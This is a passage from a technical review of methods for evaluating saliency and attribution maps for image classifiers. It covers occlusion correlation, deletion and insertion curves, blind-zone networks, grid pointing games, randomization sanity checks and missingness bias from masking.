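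| Map | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |

Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient map that passes back only positive values. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map, pixel by pixel, by an enlarged Grad-CAM map.

Selvaraju and colleagues chose occlusion as the reference because it measures the network's response directly. They concluded that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the network than all existing methods. But all five correlations are low. A correlation of 0.254 means that one ranking accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

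Rank correlation may itself be part of the reason, because it counts every patch equally and most patches in a photograph show background. Covering different patches of sky changes the class score by tiny amounts, so the order of those patches is not meaningful. Suppose two maps agree exactly on which tenth of the patches matters most, but order the patches within that tenth, and all the other patches, at random. Their expected correlation is 3p(1 − p), where p is the share of patches in the top group, which gives 0.27 for a tenth. Grad-CAM's 0.254 could therefore reflect either excellent agreement on the important region or weak agreement everywhere. Measuring the overlap between the two maps' top tenths would distinguish these cases. The occlusion map is also an imperfect reference, because it changes with the patch size and can miss redundant evidence.

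Other factors could also explain the order of the methods. On a network that CAM can use, Grad-CAM gives the same map apart from scale and negative values, so the gap between 0.254 and 0.208 probably comes from a difference between networks or layers. Guided backpropagation has a real fault, since it gives nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog" in the same photograph. But it also traces fine edges, while occlusion and Grad-CAM maps are both smooth, and two smooth maps correlate more easily. In a shorter version of the paper, Selvaraju and colleagues describe comparing the intensities of whole patches, which should reduce this effect. Photographers also tend to put the subject in the middle, so a plain blob at the centre would probably correlate with occlusion too. Without testing such a blob as a control, it is hard to say how much of the 0.254 depends on the network.

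### Correlation with LIME scores

In *Bounded logit attention*, Baumhauer, Slijepcevic and Zeppelzauer (2021) ran a similar comparison with LIME. They used the patches of a 7 by 7 grid instead of superpixels, with 1,000 random masks per image. Their network, EfficientNet-B0, also ends in a 7 by 7 grid, so each patch has a matching cell in the map.

They compared the LIME weights with CAM and with their own method, bounded logit attention (BLA). BLA adds a small module to the network that learns to weight each cell so that the network can classify the image from a few cells.

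| Images | LIME and CAM | LIME and BLA |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| 120 dog breeds | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 200 bird species | 0.08 | 0.37 |

The bird network has global average pooling and one fully connected layer, so CAM divides the class score exactly among the cells. Yet this exact account of the last layer is evidently almost useless for predicting which patches matter when hidden. One likely reason is that each cell depends on many pixels outside its own patch. Another is that hiding patches can change the activations in ways CAM cannot predict, because it describes only the intact image.

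Baumhauer and colleagues conclude that BLA is considerably more faithful than CAM on the bird images, but it is safer to conclude only that BLA is better than CAM at finding the bird.

 

The BLA module produces one weight map per image, regardless of which species the network predicts. If a map that ignores the class agrees with LIME better than CAM does, part of the agreement must come from locating the object. Baumhauer and colleagues also kept training the final layer along with the module, but computed the LIME weights on the original network.

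### Deletion and insertion tests

Deletion and insertion tests don't need a second map, because they remove or restore pixels in the order that one map ranks them. If f is the probability of the predicted class and N the number of pixels, the two curves are

D(k) = f(x with the k top-ranked pixels replaced)

I(k) = f(x with only the k top-ranked pixels visible)

Researchers summarize each curve by the area under it (AUC), which is roughly its average height:

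deletion AUC = (1/N) · Σ D(k), insertion AUC = (1/N) · Σ I(k)

The sums run from k = 1 to N. A good map has a low deletion AUC and a high insertion AUC. Many studies follow Petsiuk and colleagues in using a constant colour for deletion and blur for insertion, and the results depend on that choice of baseline.

As an invented example, divide the horse photograph into head, legs, grass and sky, and let the network give the full image a probability of 0.9 for "horse". One map ranks the regions in that order, and another ranks them in reverse:

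| Test | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, head first | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.125 |
| Deletion, sky first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.600 |
| Insertion, head first | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.825 |
| Insertion, sky first | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.350 |

The map that ranks the head first does better on both tests. If both tests use the same baseline, deleting the head and legs leaves the same image as inserting the grass and sky. A deletion test therefore measures how low the class score is when only the low-ranked pixels remain, and an insertion test measures how high it is when only the top-ranked pixels are shown.

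A good deletion score and a high correlation with an occlusion map are different kinds of agreement. An occlusion map shows the effect of removing one patch while the rest of the image stays in place, whereas a deletion curve shows the effect of removing more and more pixels together. A map can disagree with occlusion and still score best on the deletion test, as integrated gradients did on the handwritten zero. Rank correlation also counts a mistake in ordering two patches of sky as much as a mistake about the head, but swapping two regions that hardly affect the output barely changes the deletion curve.

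### A broad map beats a sharp one

Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, ran both tests on a small CNN that recognizes the 38 hand signs of the Bangla alphabet. They used 200 test images and a blurred baseline:

| Map | Deletion AUC | Insertion AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 |
| Random order | 0.211 | 0.605 |

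The Grad-CAM++ maps look more precise because they fit tightly around the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps cover the whole hand and a little beyond. To explain the result, Ahmed and Syfullah suggest that the network uses the whole hand, so the sharper maps leave out evidence.

They also multiplied each image by its map, which darkens the regions where the map has low values. The network's confidence fell by an average of 97.4% with Grad-CAM++ and 53.7% with Grad-CAM. This test favours broad maps, since a compact map darkens more of the image. Deletion and insertion compare the two methods more fairly because they change the same number of pixels at each step for both.

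Ahmed and Syfullah take the lead over the random order as confirmation that the network relies on the highlighted region. But the random order is a weak baseline. It scatters its changes over the whole image, and the network can often recognize a sign from scattered pixels on a blurred background (insertion AUC 0.605). The signs also differ only in the hands, so any program that finds hands would probably beat the random order. When Ahmed and Syfullah randomized the network's last layers, the Grad-CAM maps became almost uniform. Grad-CAM therefore depends on the network's weights and doesn't just detect edges or hands, but a comparison with a hand-shaped control would show how much it adds.

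### Removing the least important pixels first

Some tests remove the lowest-ranked pixels first. In *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, Farvardin and Chapman (2026) tested a CNN whose design makes the Grad-CAM map easy to obtain. The network reserves about six of its last feature maps for each class and averages them to get the class score. Because every activation in these maps has the same effect on the score, the average of the maps is exactly the Grad-CAM map for that class.

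Farvardin and Chapman measured accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes as they removed a growing share of each image. They describe removing the most important pixels, but they count high accuracy as a success and credit the best maps with protecting relevant pixels. Their results make sense only if they removed the least important pixels first.

All the maps did better than a random order. With up to 20% of the pixels removed, RISE and occlusion did best, and removing a few pixels in the order they gave even raised accuracy. Between 40% and 60%, the network's own maps and Grad-CAM did about as well as the perturbation methods, and beyond 60% they did better than occlusion.

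Farvardin and Chapman suggest that RISE and occlusion led at the start because they can identify pixels that count against the class. The network's own maps contain no negative values, so a patch of grass that lowers the score may get the same zero as a patch with no effect. This explanation is plausible, and repeating the experiment with the occlusion map's negative values set to zero would test it. The early lead also shows that the best method can depend on how much of the image the experimenter removes, which a single AUC does not show.

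### Stronger controls for AI-image detectors

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) used harder controls in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*. Their detector for AI-generated photographs in product reviews is a vision transformer with a small classifier on top, not a CNN, so the results are only indirect evidence about CNNs.

Kuturin and colleagues blurred regions in the order given by each map, averaged the drop in the detector's score, and subtracted the drop for a random map. A method passed only if the 95% confidence interval for this advantage lay above zero. A blob at the centre of the image and a map of the image's edges served as two more controls that did not use the detector. The test images were 200 real photographs that an AI tool had edited in one place and 60 fully generated ones. For the edited photographs, they also measured how well each map matched the edited area, using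 average precision, which is 1 for a perfect match. Asterisks mark intervals that include zero.

| Map | Advantage, edited | Advantage, generated | Match with edited area |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.177 | 0.106 | – |
| Occlusion | 0.176 | 0.113 | 0.256 |
| Attention rollout | 0.159 | 0.078 | 0.360 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.119 | 0.069 | 0.180 |
| LayerCAM | 0.025* | 0.015* | 0.164 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.006* | −0.042 | 0.112 |
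| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002* | −0.016* | 0.183 |
| Centre blob | 0.037* | −0.058 | 0.462 |
| Edge map | 0.015* | −0.037* | 0.380 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0.170 |

Attention rollout estimates how information from each patch spreads through a transformer's layers. The table leaves out how well RISE's maps match the edited area because only five of them had any positive values.

Of the 15 methods in the full benchmark, only the three relatives of CAM failed on the edited photographs. Those methods were designed for CNN feature maps, and adapting them to a transformer requires choices about layers and normalization that can change the map, so their failure here doesn't contradict Grad-CAM's good results on the sign-language CNN.

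The centre blob matched the edited area far better than occlusion did, but blurring the centre had no clear advantage over blurring random regions. On fully generated images, blurring the centre did worse than blurring random regions. A benchmark that checked only the match with the edited area would have ranked the centre blob above occlusion, even though the blob was made without using the detector.

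The results also depended on the detector. An earlier version called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, and no method clearly beat the random map on edited photographs when tested with that version. If the detector's output barely responds to the edit, a removal test has little to measure, even when the map is good.

Kuturin and colleagues acknowledge that their test favours perturbation methods, because it blurs regions and their version of occlusion does the same. When they repeated the test on the earlier detector, filling regions with the average colour instead of blurring them, their region-based methods went from worse than random to better than random. This reversal is weak evidence, since none of the intervals excluded zero. One method beat the random map in only 53 of 120 images, and a handful of photographs produced most of its average advantage. Still, the lead of RISE and occlusion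 on the newer detector was measured only with blur.

### Maps trained to pass the test

If deletion and insertion curves define a good map, one can train a program to produce maps that score well on them, as Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) did in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to rank an image's pixels while the classifier stays fixed. At each training step, it keeps the k top-ranked pixels for six random values of k, fills the rest with zeros, blur or noise, and adjusts the ranking to raise the probability of the original class. After training, it takes about 0.004 seconds per map, compared with 13 seconds for RISE.

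Møller and colleagues tested nine methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers, three CNNs and one transformer (ViT). The score is the insertion AUC minus the deletion AUC, so higher is better:

| Map | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.484 | 0.321 | 0.502 | 0.254 |
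| Integrated gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 |
| Gradient | 0.396 | 0.158 | 0.296 | 0.325 |

Ra-NEM ranked first on three networks but fifth on VGG16, where RISE ranked first. RISE did worse than integrated gradients on ConvNeXt and ViT. Møller and colleagues suspect that smooth maps suit ResNet50 and VGG16 but not networks that first cut the image into patches, such as ConvNeXt and ViT. Whatever the reason, a ranking of methods from one CNN may not hold for another.

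The ranking of methods may not even hold for the same CNN. In the main comparison, which uses zeros for deletion and blur for insertion, integrated gradients beats RISE on ConvNeXt. In a separate comparison that uses the same filling for both tests, RISE beats integrated gradients whether the filling is zeros, blur or noise. Møller and colleagues describe the ranking as stable, but it is stable only within the separate comparison. They also report that Ra-NEM leads the runner-up by 0.095 on ConvNeXt, but their detailed results give 0.468 against 0.440, a lead of 0.028.

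Ra-NEM's high scores are unsurprising because it trains on nearly the same test, with the same kinds of filling. Møller and colleagues also measured how much of an image they had to remove before the label changed. On ResNet50 it was 17% with Ra-NEM, 24% with RISE and 31% with integrated gradients. This is still a deletion test, so it cannot show whether the maps describe how the network processes an intact photograph. A mask's shape can also add evidence for a label. Ra-NEM sometimes marks the outline of an object, such as a hammerhead, and the classifier might label a hammer-shaped set of pixels on a blank background as a hammer, whatever the pixels contain.

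Even a perfectly trained map can miss the best set of regions for some values of k, because it uses the same ranking for all of them. Suppose a horse's body alone gives a probability of 0.5, the ears or tail alone give 0.2, the ears and tail together give 0.9, and the body with either of them gives 0.6. The best single region is the body, but the best pair is the ears and tail. A ranking that puts the body first can't have the ears and tail as its top two, so any single map misses the best choice at k = 1 or k = 2. Møller and colleagues prove that their approach finds the best set of every size if each best set contains the smaller ones, but they concede that this condition is unrealistic for many networks.

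### The missing test of CNN Fixations

None of these studies includes CNN Fixations, and Mopuri and colleagues did not compare fixations with occlusion maps or deletion curves. How well fixations agree with removal tests is therefore unknown.

A direct test could use VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on a few thousand photographs, including some that the networks misclassify. The experimenter would blur the fixations into a density map, as Mopuri and colleagues do, then remove and restore pixels in order of density. The map should keep the isolated fixations that the published method deletes, because some may mark a watermark or other small clue. The experimenter should compute each curve with at least two fillings for the removed pixels, such as blur and the average colour.

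The controls matter more than the number of photographs. One control would move the same pattern of fixations to another part of the image, keeping the number and spacing of the removed pixels. Another would remove the pixels at fixations traced from the runner-up class. If this lowers the predicted class's score just as much, the trace doesn't explain why that class scored highest. Fixations from a network with random weights are an especially useful control, since Mopuri and colleagues found that they still landed on meaningful locations. If removing those pixels lowered the trained network's score just as much, the learned weights would add nothing to the map.

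To compare fixations with occlusion, one could count the fixations in each cell of a 14 by 14 grid and cover the same cells one at a time. Many cells would contain no fixations and tie for last place, so the overlap between the two methods' top tenths of cells would be more informative than the rank correlation alone.

Fixations may score better on insertion tests than on deletion tests. If the trace ends on one part of the object that is enough to identify it, such as a horse's head, restoring that part would quickly bring back the label, but if it were removed, the network could still predict the same label from the legs.

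## Which methods are right when the regions a network can use are known?

Localization and removal tests are indirect because nobody knows in advance which pixels a trained CNN relies on. But researchers can build a network in which some pixels cannot affect the class score. An attribution map that marks those pixels as evidence is wrong, even if it looks plausible. A map that leaves them blank may still be wrong about the rest of the image.

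### A network with a blind zone

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, made such a network from VGG-16. They removed the last max pooling layer, so the first fully connected layer takes its input from feature maps of 14 by 14 cells. They then set this layer's weights for the bottom nine rows of cells to zero and kept them at zero while training the network on ImageNet, so only the top five rows can affect the score.

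The bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the photograph, cannot affect the output. This is less than nine fourteenths of the photograph because the receptive fields of the top five rows extend far below their own patches. The centre of the fifth row is near pixel row 72, and its 196-pixel receptive field extends 98 pixels below that, to row 170.

The network's top five predictions still included the right class for 87.0% of the validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same network with no weights set to zero. Taimeskhanov and colleagues think the drop in accuracy is small because the subject of an ImageNet photograph is usually near the centre.

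For the test, they made two sets of 100 images with one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the blind zone. Images in the first set combine the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph with the bottom 54 rows of another. An image generator produced the second set from prompts that asked for one animal stacked on top of another. The measure is

μ = ‖map inside the blind zone‖ / ‖whole map‖

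where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared values. A correct map scores zero. The average scores, in percent, were:

| Method | Combined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

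A map with the same value everywhere would score √(54/224), or about 49%, so these percentages are not shares of the map's total importance. If each zone had a single brightness, Grad-CAM's 22.7% would mean the blind zone was about 41% as bright as the rest of the map. This is a serious error because the correct brightness is zero. EigenCAM, which extracts the main pattern in the feature maps without using the class, scores slightly worse than a uniform map.

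Every method in the table except HiResCAM gives each feature map a single weight, which applies even in the bottom nine rows, where the network ignores the map. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM set their weights by perturbation, and Opti-CAM searches for the weights that maximize the class score of a masked image, but all three still use one weight per map. The gradient that HiResCAM uses is zero in those nine rows, so its perfect score follows from its definition.

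Each test image has a second animal of the same class in the blind zone, which makes the error as visible as possible. If the zone contained only plain grass, Grad-CAM would probably mark less of it. The error also requires a network that weights positions differently, as VGG-16 can, so it would not appear at the last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet.

### HiResCAM's opposite error

The HiResCAM map for this network is always blank from pixel row 89 down, which is 61% of the image. Only the pixels below row 170, 24% of the image, cannot affect the score. Rows 89 to 170 can affect it because they lie in the receptive fields of the top five rows of cells. An animal's legs in those rows could therefore help produce the label without appearing on the map.

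The error arises when software enlarges the grid of cells to the size of the photograph. The measure μ doesn't penalize this error, because it counts only importance inside the blind zone. A map with one bright pixel in the top row and nothing else would also get a perfect score.

### A theorem about untrained networks

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that Grad-CAM makes this kind of error on average in a simple network before training. The theorem has these conditions:

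- The network has one convolutional layer, which replaces negative results with zero, followed by max pooling and one fully connected layer.
- The fully connected layer's weights for the lower half of the feature maps are zero.
- All other weights are independent random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance.
- The convolutional layer has more than 20 filters.

Under these conditions, the expected Grad-CAM value of a cell is positive wherever the image patch beneath it is not completely black, including in the lower half. The guaranteed minimum of this expected value increases with the patch's brightness and, roughly, with the square root of the number of filters.

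The theorem concerns an average over many random networks, so it doesn't guarantee that Grad-CAM will mark a given cell in a given network. In a random network, the weighted sum of feature maps at a cell is as likely to be negative as positive, so it averages zero over many such networks. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, which makes the average positive. The theorem's minimum for this average is the same for the visible and the invisible half. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite research suggesting that some networks stay close to their initial weights during training, but their results on a trained VGG-16 are much better evidence about networks that people use.

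### Grids of disconnected images

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, tested a wider range of methods. They started from an existing test, the Grid Pointing Game (GridPG), which combines four photographs of different classes in a 2 by 2 grid. The network must have classified each photograph with at least 99% confidence on its own. For one of the four classes, the score is

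L = positive attribution in the quarter with that class / positive attribution in the whole grid

A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores 0.25.

GridPG assumes that evidence for a class comes only from that class's quarter of the grid. In one grid with two breeds of dog, the occlusion map for the first dog also marked the second. The two dogs share features, and the second dog affected the score for the first dog's class, so the occlusion map was right but GridPG counted it as an error.

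Rao and colleagues' stricter test, DiFull, removes this possibility. It passes each quarter through the convolutional layers separately and gives each its own final classifier, so the other three quarters cannot affect its score. The top-left and bottom-right photographs show the same class, so a method that marks everything resembling that class, whether or not the network used it, will mark both.

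They ran each method on VGG19 and ResNet-152 at the input, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer. The results for the first and last of these were:

| Method | GridPG, input | GridPG, last layer | DiFull, input | DiFull, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Near chance | High | Near perfect | Near perfect |
| Grad-CAM | Below chance (VGG19) | High | Poor | Lower than on GridPG |
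| Occlusion | Good on about half the images | Higher | High | Slightly lower |
| RISE | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |

Occlusion scores well on DiFull because covering a disconnected quarter cannot change the output. Its score drops slightly at later layers, where the covering patch is larger relative to the grid and more often crosses a border. Rao and colleagues attribute RISE's poor results to its random masks, which assign attribution to irrelevant pixels that happen to be visible with relevant ones. The scoring may also contribute, because RISE gives irrelevant pixels nonzero values, which L counts as positive attribution unless one subtracts the overall average.

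Grad-CAM divides the score exactly in an ordinary ResNet, but on DiFull it marks both copies of the repeated class, even with ResNet-152. This happens because DiFull replaces global average pooling with pooling inside one quarter of the grid. The gradient is zero in the other three quarters, but Grad-CAM averages it and applies the resulting weight across the whole grid. LayerCAM avoids this error because it does not average the gradients.

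### Why the layer matters

Applying a method at the last convolutional layer treats all earlier layers as fixed preprocessing. The method then has to explain only the final classifier, whose inputs already respond to large parts of objects. A map computed at the input has to account for the whole network, and the gradients there are much noisier. Many studies compare integrated gradients at the input with Grad-CAM at the last layer, which gives the two methods tasks of different difficulty. When Rao and colleagues applied both at the last layer, the two methods located the right quarter about equally well.

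Noise explains much of the low score at the input. On VGG19, blurring the integrated-gradients map with a window 257 pixels wide, more than half the width of the grid, raised its GridPG score above Grad-CAM's last-layer score. Individual pixels had looked almost random, but their local averages pointed to the correct quarter. The blur also spread some importance across the borders, which slightly lowered the score on DiFull.

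A near-perfect DiFull score can be easy to get, because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero and any method that multiplies by the gradient will leave that pixel blank. Random noise confined to the connected quarter would also score 1. Rao and colleagues call a high score necessary but not sufficient for a good method, because the test does not measure how accurate the map is inside that quarter.

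### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) can check differences within an object because a program draws all its images. Each of 50 invented bird species has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. To remove a part, the program draws the same scene without it, which leaves no grey patch or blur. Half of the training images had a random number of parts missing, so incomplete birds were not a new kind of input for the networks.

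One test removes each part in turn and compares the drop in the class score with the importance the map gives that part. Hesse and colleagues rescale the rank correlation ρ to between 0 and 1, but the table below gives the unscaled ρ. Another test keeps only the parts the map marks as important and checks whether the prediction stays the same. A third removes those parts and checks whether the prediction changes.

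| Network | Map | Correlation with removal effect | Prediction kept by marked parts | Prediction changed without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 97% | 93% |
| VGG16 | RISE | 0.46 | 73% | 70% |
| VGG16 | Integrated gradients | 0.34 | 92% | 92% |
| VGG16 | Input × gradient | 0.10 | 71% | 69% |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 94% | 88% |
| ResNet-50 | RISE | 0.12 | 75% | 74% |
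| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.10 | 74% | 69% |
| ResNet-50 | Input × gradient | 0.08 | 61% | 53% |

Integrated gradients usually found a set of parts that was enough for the prediction, but its ranking of the parts agreed only weakly with the effect of removing each one. Hesse and colleagues found the same weak agreement in all the methods they examined. They suggest that either the maps fail to show relative importance, or one number per part is too simple to describe the network.

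The second explanation is plausible because the parts are redundant. They allow 2,592 combinations and only 50 are in use, so a bird that has lost one part usually still matches only one species. The tail and the wings might each help to identify it, even though removing either one has little effect. The correlation test assumes that the network processes each part separately, and Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this need not be true.

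Grad-CAM ranked first on VGG16 but near the bottom on ResNet-50. Hesse and colleagues suspect that coarse maps handle small parts poorly, and ResNet-50's last feature maps are coarser than VGG16's. The order of the methods on ResNet-50 is uncertain, because training a network a second time changed the correlation by up to about 0.06 in their checks, which is more than the gap between RISE and Grad-CAM.

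The clean removals have two drawbacks. The networks had to learn from incomplete birds, and the drawings are much simpler than photographs. Hesse and colleagues recommend using FunnyBirds together with tests on natural images.

### Randomized weights

Another test replaces the trained weights with random numbers and checks whether the map changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced this test and applied it to Inception v3 in 17 stages, starting at the output. Sixt and colleagues used it on excitation backprop.

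The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, but the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed, even after every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM failed this randomization test even though it had the highest correlation with occlusion in the comparison by Selvaraju and colleagues.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization. The method multiplies the gradient by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so the image can still be seen even when the gradient is random. But the signs changed, and the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to about zero almost as soon as randomization began. Looking only at absolute values could have hidden this.

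In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the labels. The gradient maps changed again, but guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence.

Later research supports the basic idea but not its use for ranking methods. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove that a common measure of image similarity gives excellent scores to maps of random noise, because two unrelated noise maps are never similar. They also argue that a faithful map should sometimes stay the same when the weights of later layers are randomized. If the early layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, whether its weights are trained or random, so the lake should be blank on both maps.

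Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient in an occlusion test that blurred image regions, although the gradient did better in the randomization check. Both results can be right. Trained networks usually rely on conspicuous objects, so a method that finds those objects regardless of the weights will often predict the effects of removing regions.

The choice of images also affects the test result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these pictures. It marked the relevant object for the trained network and produced a visibly different map for the random one. In a picture with a single object, both networks may respond to the same place, which makes their maps harder to tell apart. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency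 maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, of the methods it tested, all those that leave the gradients unmodified are sensitive to randomization.

The choice of similarity measure can also change the result. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared maps of a vision transformer before and after full randomization, using 28 images. The RISE maps had a cosine similarity of 0.999, which suggests no change, but their rank correlation was −0.08 and their top tenths overlapped by 9.6%, about what chance would give. The cosine similarity was high because smooth maps resemble each other in overall shape.

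*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the routes that relevance takes through the network instead of the finished maps. The routes differed between trained and randomized networks even when the maps looked alike. This could help researchers study a method, but a user who sees only the maps cannot tell the networks apart. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation methods, still lists randomization as a test of faithfulness. Randomization seems best suited to rejecting maps that don't depend on the weights at all.

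### Would CNN Fixations enter a blind zone?

None of these experiments included CNN Fixations, so we can only infer from its rules how it would perform. In the blind-zone network, the first fully connected layer gives the bottom nine rows of cells weights of zero. At such a layer, Mopuri and colleagues keep an input only if its activation times its weight is positive. That product is zero for the bottom nine rows, so the trace can continue only from the top five.

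The published shortcut keeps the trace at the same position through the convolutional layers, and each pooling layer moves it only within a 2 by 2 block, so every path ends in the 16 by 16 pixel patch beneath the cell where it started. All fixations would lie in pixel rows 1 to 80, and μ would be zero before blurring. Like HiResCAM, CNN Fixations would also make the opposite error, because no fixation could land in rows 81 to 170, where pixels can affect the score. The slower option, which moves to the largest product, could reach those rows but could not go past row 170.

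The inference is less favourable if the zero weights are inside a convolutional layer. A neuron at the edge of the blind zone may take all its input from cells to one side and have a zero weight for the cell directly below it. The shortcut would still move to that cell and enter the blind zone. The rule for choosing a channel can also fail, because it takes the largest sum even when that sum isn't positive. If a neuron is active only because of its added constant, and every connected channel contributes a negative sum, the rule chooses a disconnected channel, whose sum is zero.

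Pixels can also be irrelevant because their effects cancel out. Suppose an input of 6 reaches the class score through two neurons that copy it, one with a weight of 1 and the other with a weight of −1. Another input contributes 3. The score is 3 whatever the first input is, so the gradient and occlusion give the first input zero. CNN Fixations would list it, because one of the two products of its value and the weights is positive. Excitation backprop would give it 6/(6 + 3), or two thirds, of the probability.

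Rao and colleagues show this kind of error in a layer-wise relevance propagation rule that passes back only positive contributions. *Playing the Network Backward* equates that rule with excitation backprop. Exact cancellation is unlikely in a trained network, but partial cancellation is probably common. A network with cancelling paths would therefore be a harder test of CNN Fixations than one with zero weights.

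## When does removing pixels give a misleading answer?

A removal test is meant to measure how the output changes when the network loses information, but the replacement pixels can also change the output. If black squares cover a horse's legs and the score for "horse" falls, the cause may be the missing legs, or the squares may count as evidence for another class.

### Black squares and crossword puzzles

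Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches in ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50 mislabelled a picture of a flatworm as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling" whichever patches they removed. They call this distortion missingness bias, meaning that the network's errors come from the black patches and not from what is left of the photograph.

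Across 10,000 validation images, ResNet-50's predictions also became concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", when half of each image was black. Even with only a quarter of each image hidden, any new labels had little to do with the original ones.

Removing the least important patches first also changed ResNet-50's predicted labels quickly. This is slightly weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because Jain and colleagues ranked the patches with a saliency map, which may itself be wrong. The concentration of predictions in unrelated classes is better evidence, since removing part of a flatworm should not change the prediction to a crossword puzzle.

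Filling the removed pixels with the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel gave results much like black. Blur reduced the bias, but it also removes less information, since people could still roughly recognise the object in a completely blurred image. VGG-16 and Inception v3 showed the same bias as ResNet-50.

Missingness bias can make a comparison of maps meaningless. Jain and colleagues computed LIME maps for ResNet-50 with eight filling colours, and the top-ranked patches for two different colours agreed hardly more than random choices would. They also blacked out the top patches from four sources: the network's own LIME map, those of a second ResNet-50 trained from a different random start and a vision transformer, and a random ranking. All four flipped the label at about the same rate. The masks from Fong and Vedaldi's search also did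 no better than random ones.

### Networks that can skip patches

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each one into a list of numbers, called a token, that also records the patch's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so an experimenter can leave out a patch's token instead of painting over the patch. When Jain and colleagues did this with a small transformer, ViT-S, it usually kept its label even with large parts of the image missing. When the label did change, it was usually to a related one, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm. In the test with four rankings, the transformer's own LIME map now clearly did best, and the random ranking and the ResNet's map had little effect.

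Only part of this advantage comes from leaving tokens out. ViT-S was also much less biased than ResNet-50 when both processed black patches.

Transformers are not immune, though. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a transformer correctly labelled "tumor". When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the label changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. To measure such bias over many images, they compare how often the network predicts each class with and without masks:

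bias = Σ q(c) · log( q(c) / p(c) )

Here p(c) is the share of complete images that get label c, and q(c) is the share of masked images that get it. The bias is zero when the two shares are equal for every label. If a network labels half of the complete scans healthy but 90% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.9·log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms.

Some of that shift can be legitimate, because a scan with its tumour hidden looks healthy. But Sridhar and colleagues found that the shift persisted when they avoided masking the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be.

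Training can also make a CNN less sensitive to masks. Jain and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 on images in which a random half of the patches were black. The new network's label changed much less readily than the ordinary ResNet-50's, and its LIME map beat the other three rankings. The earlier tie was therefore mostly due to the ordinary network's reaction to black patches, rather than to LIME being unable to find useful regions in a ResNet.

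### How the baseline can reverse a ranking

The choice of baseline matters even for a model with no missingness bias at all. Take a linear score with two inputs,

f = 3·x1 + 1·x2

at x1 = 1 and x2 = 5, so that f = 8. Setting x1 to zero lowers the score by 3, and setting x2 to zero lowers it by 5, so x2 seems more important. Now leave the values in place and add random noise with a mean of 0.5. On average, noise in x1 changes the score by 3 · 0.5 = 1.5 and noise in x2 changes it by 0.5, so x1 seems more important.

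The order flips because zeroing measures contribution and the noise measures sensitivity, as with the two investments in Ancona and colleagues' example. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives the map (3, 5), which matches the zeroing test, while the plain gradient, (3, 1), matches the noise test.

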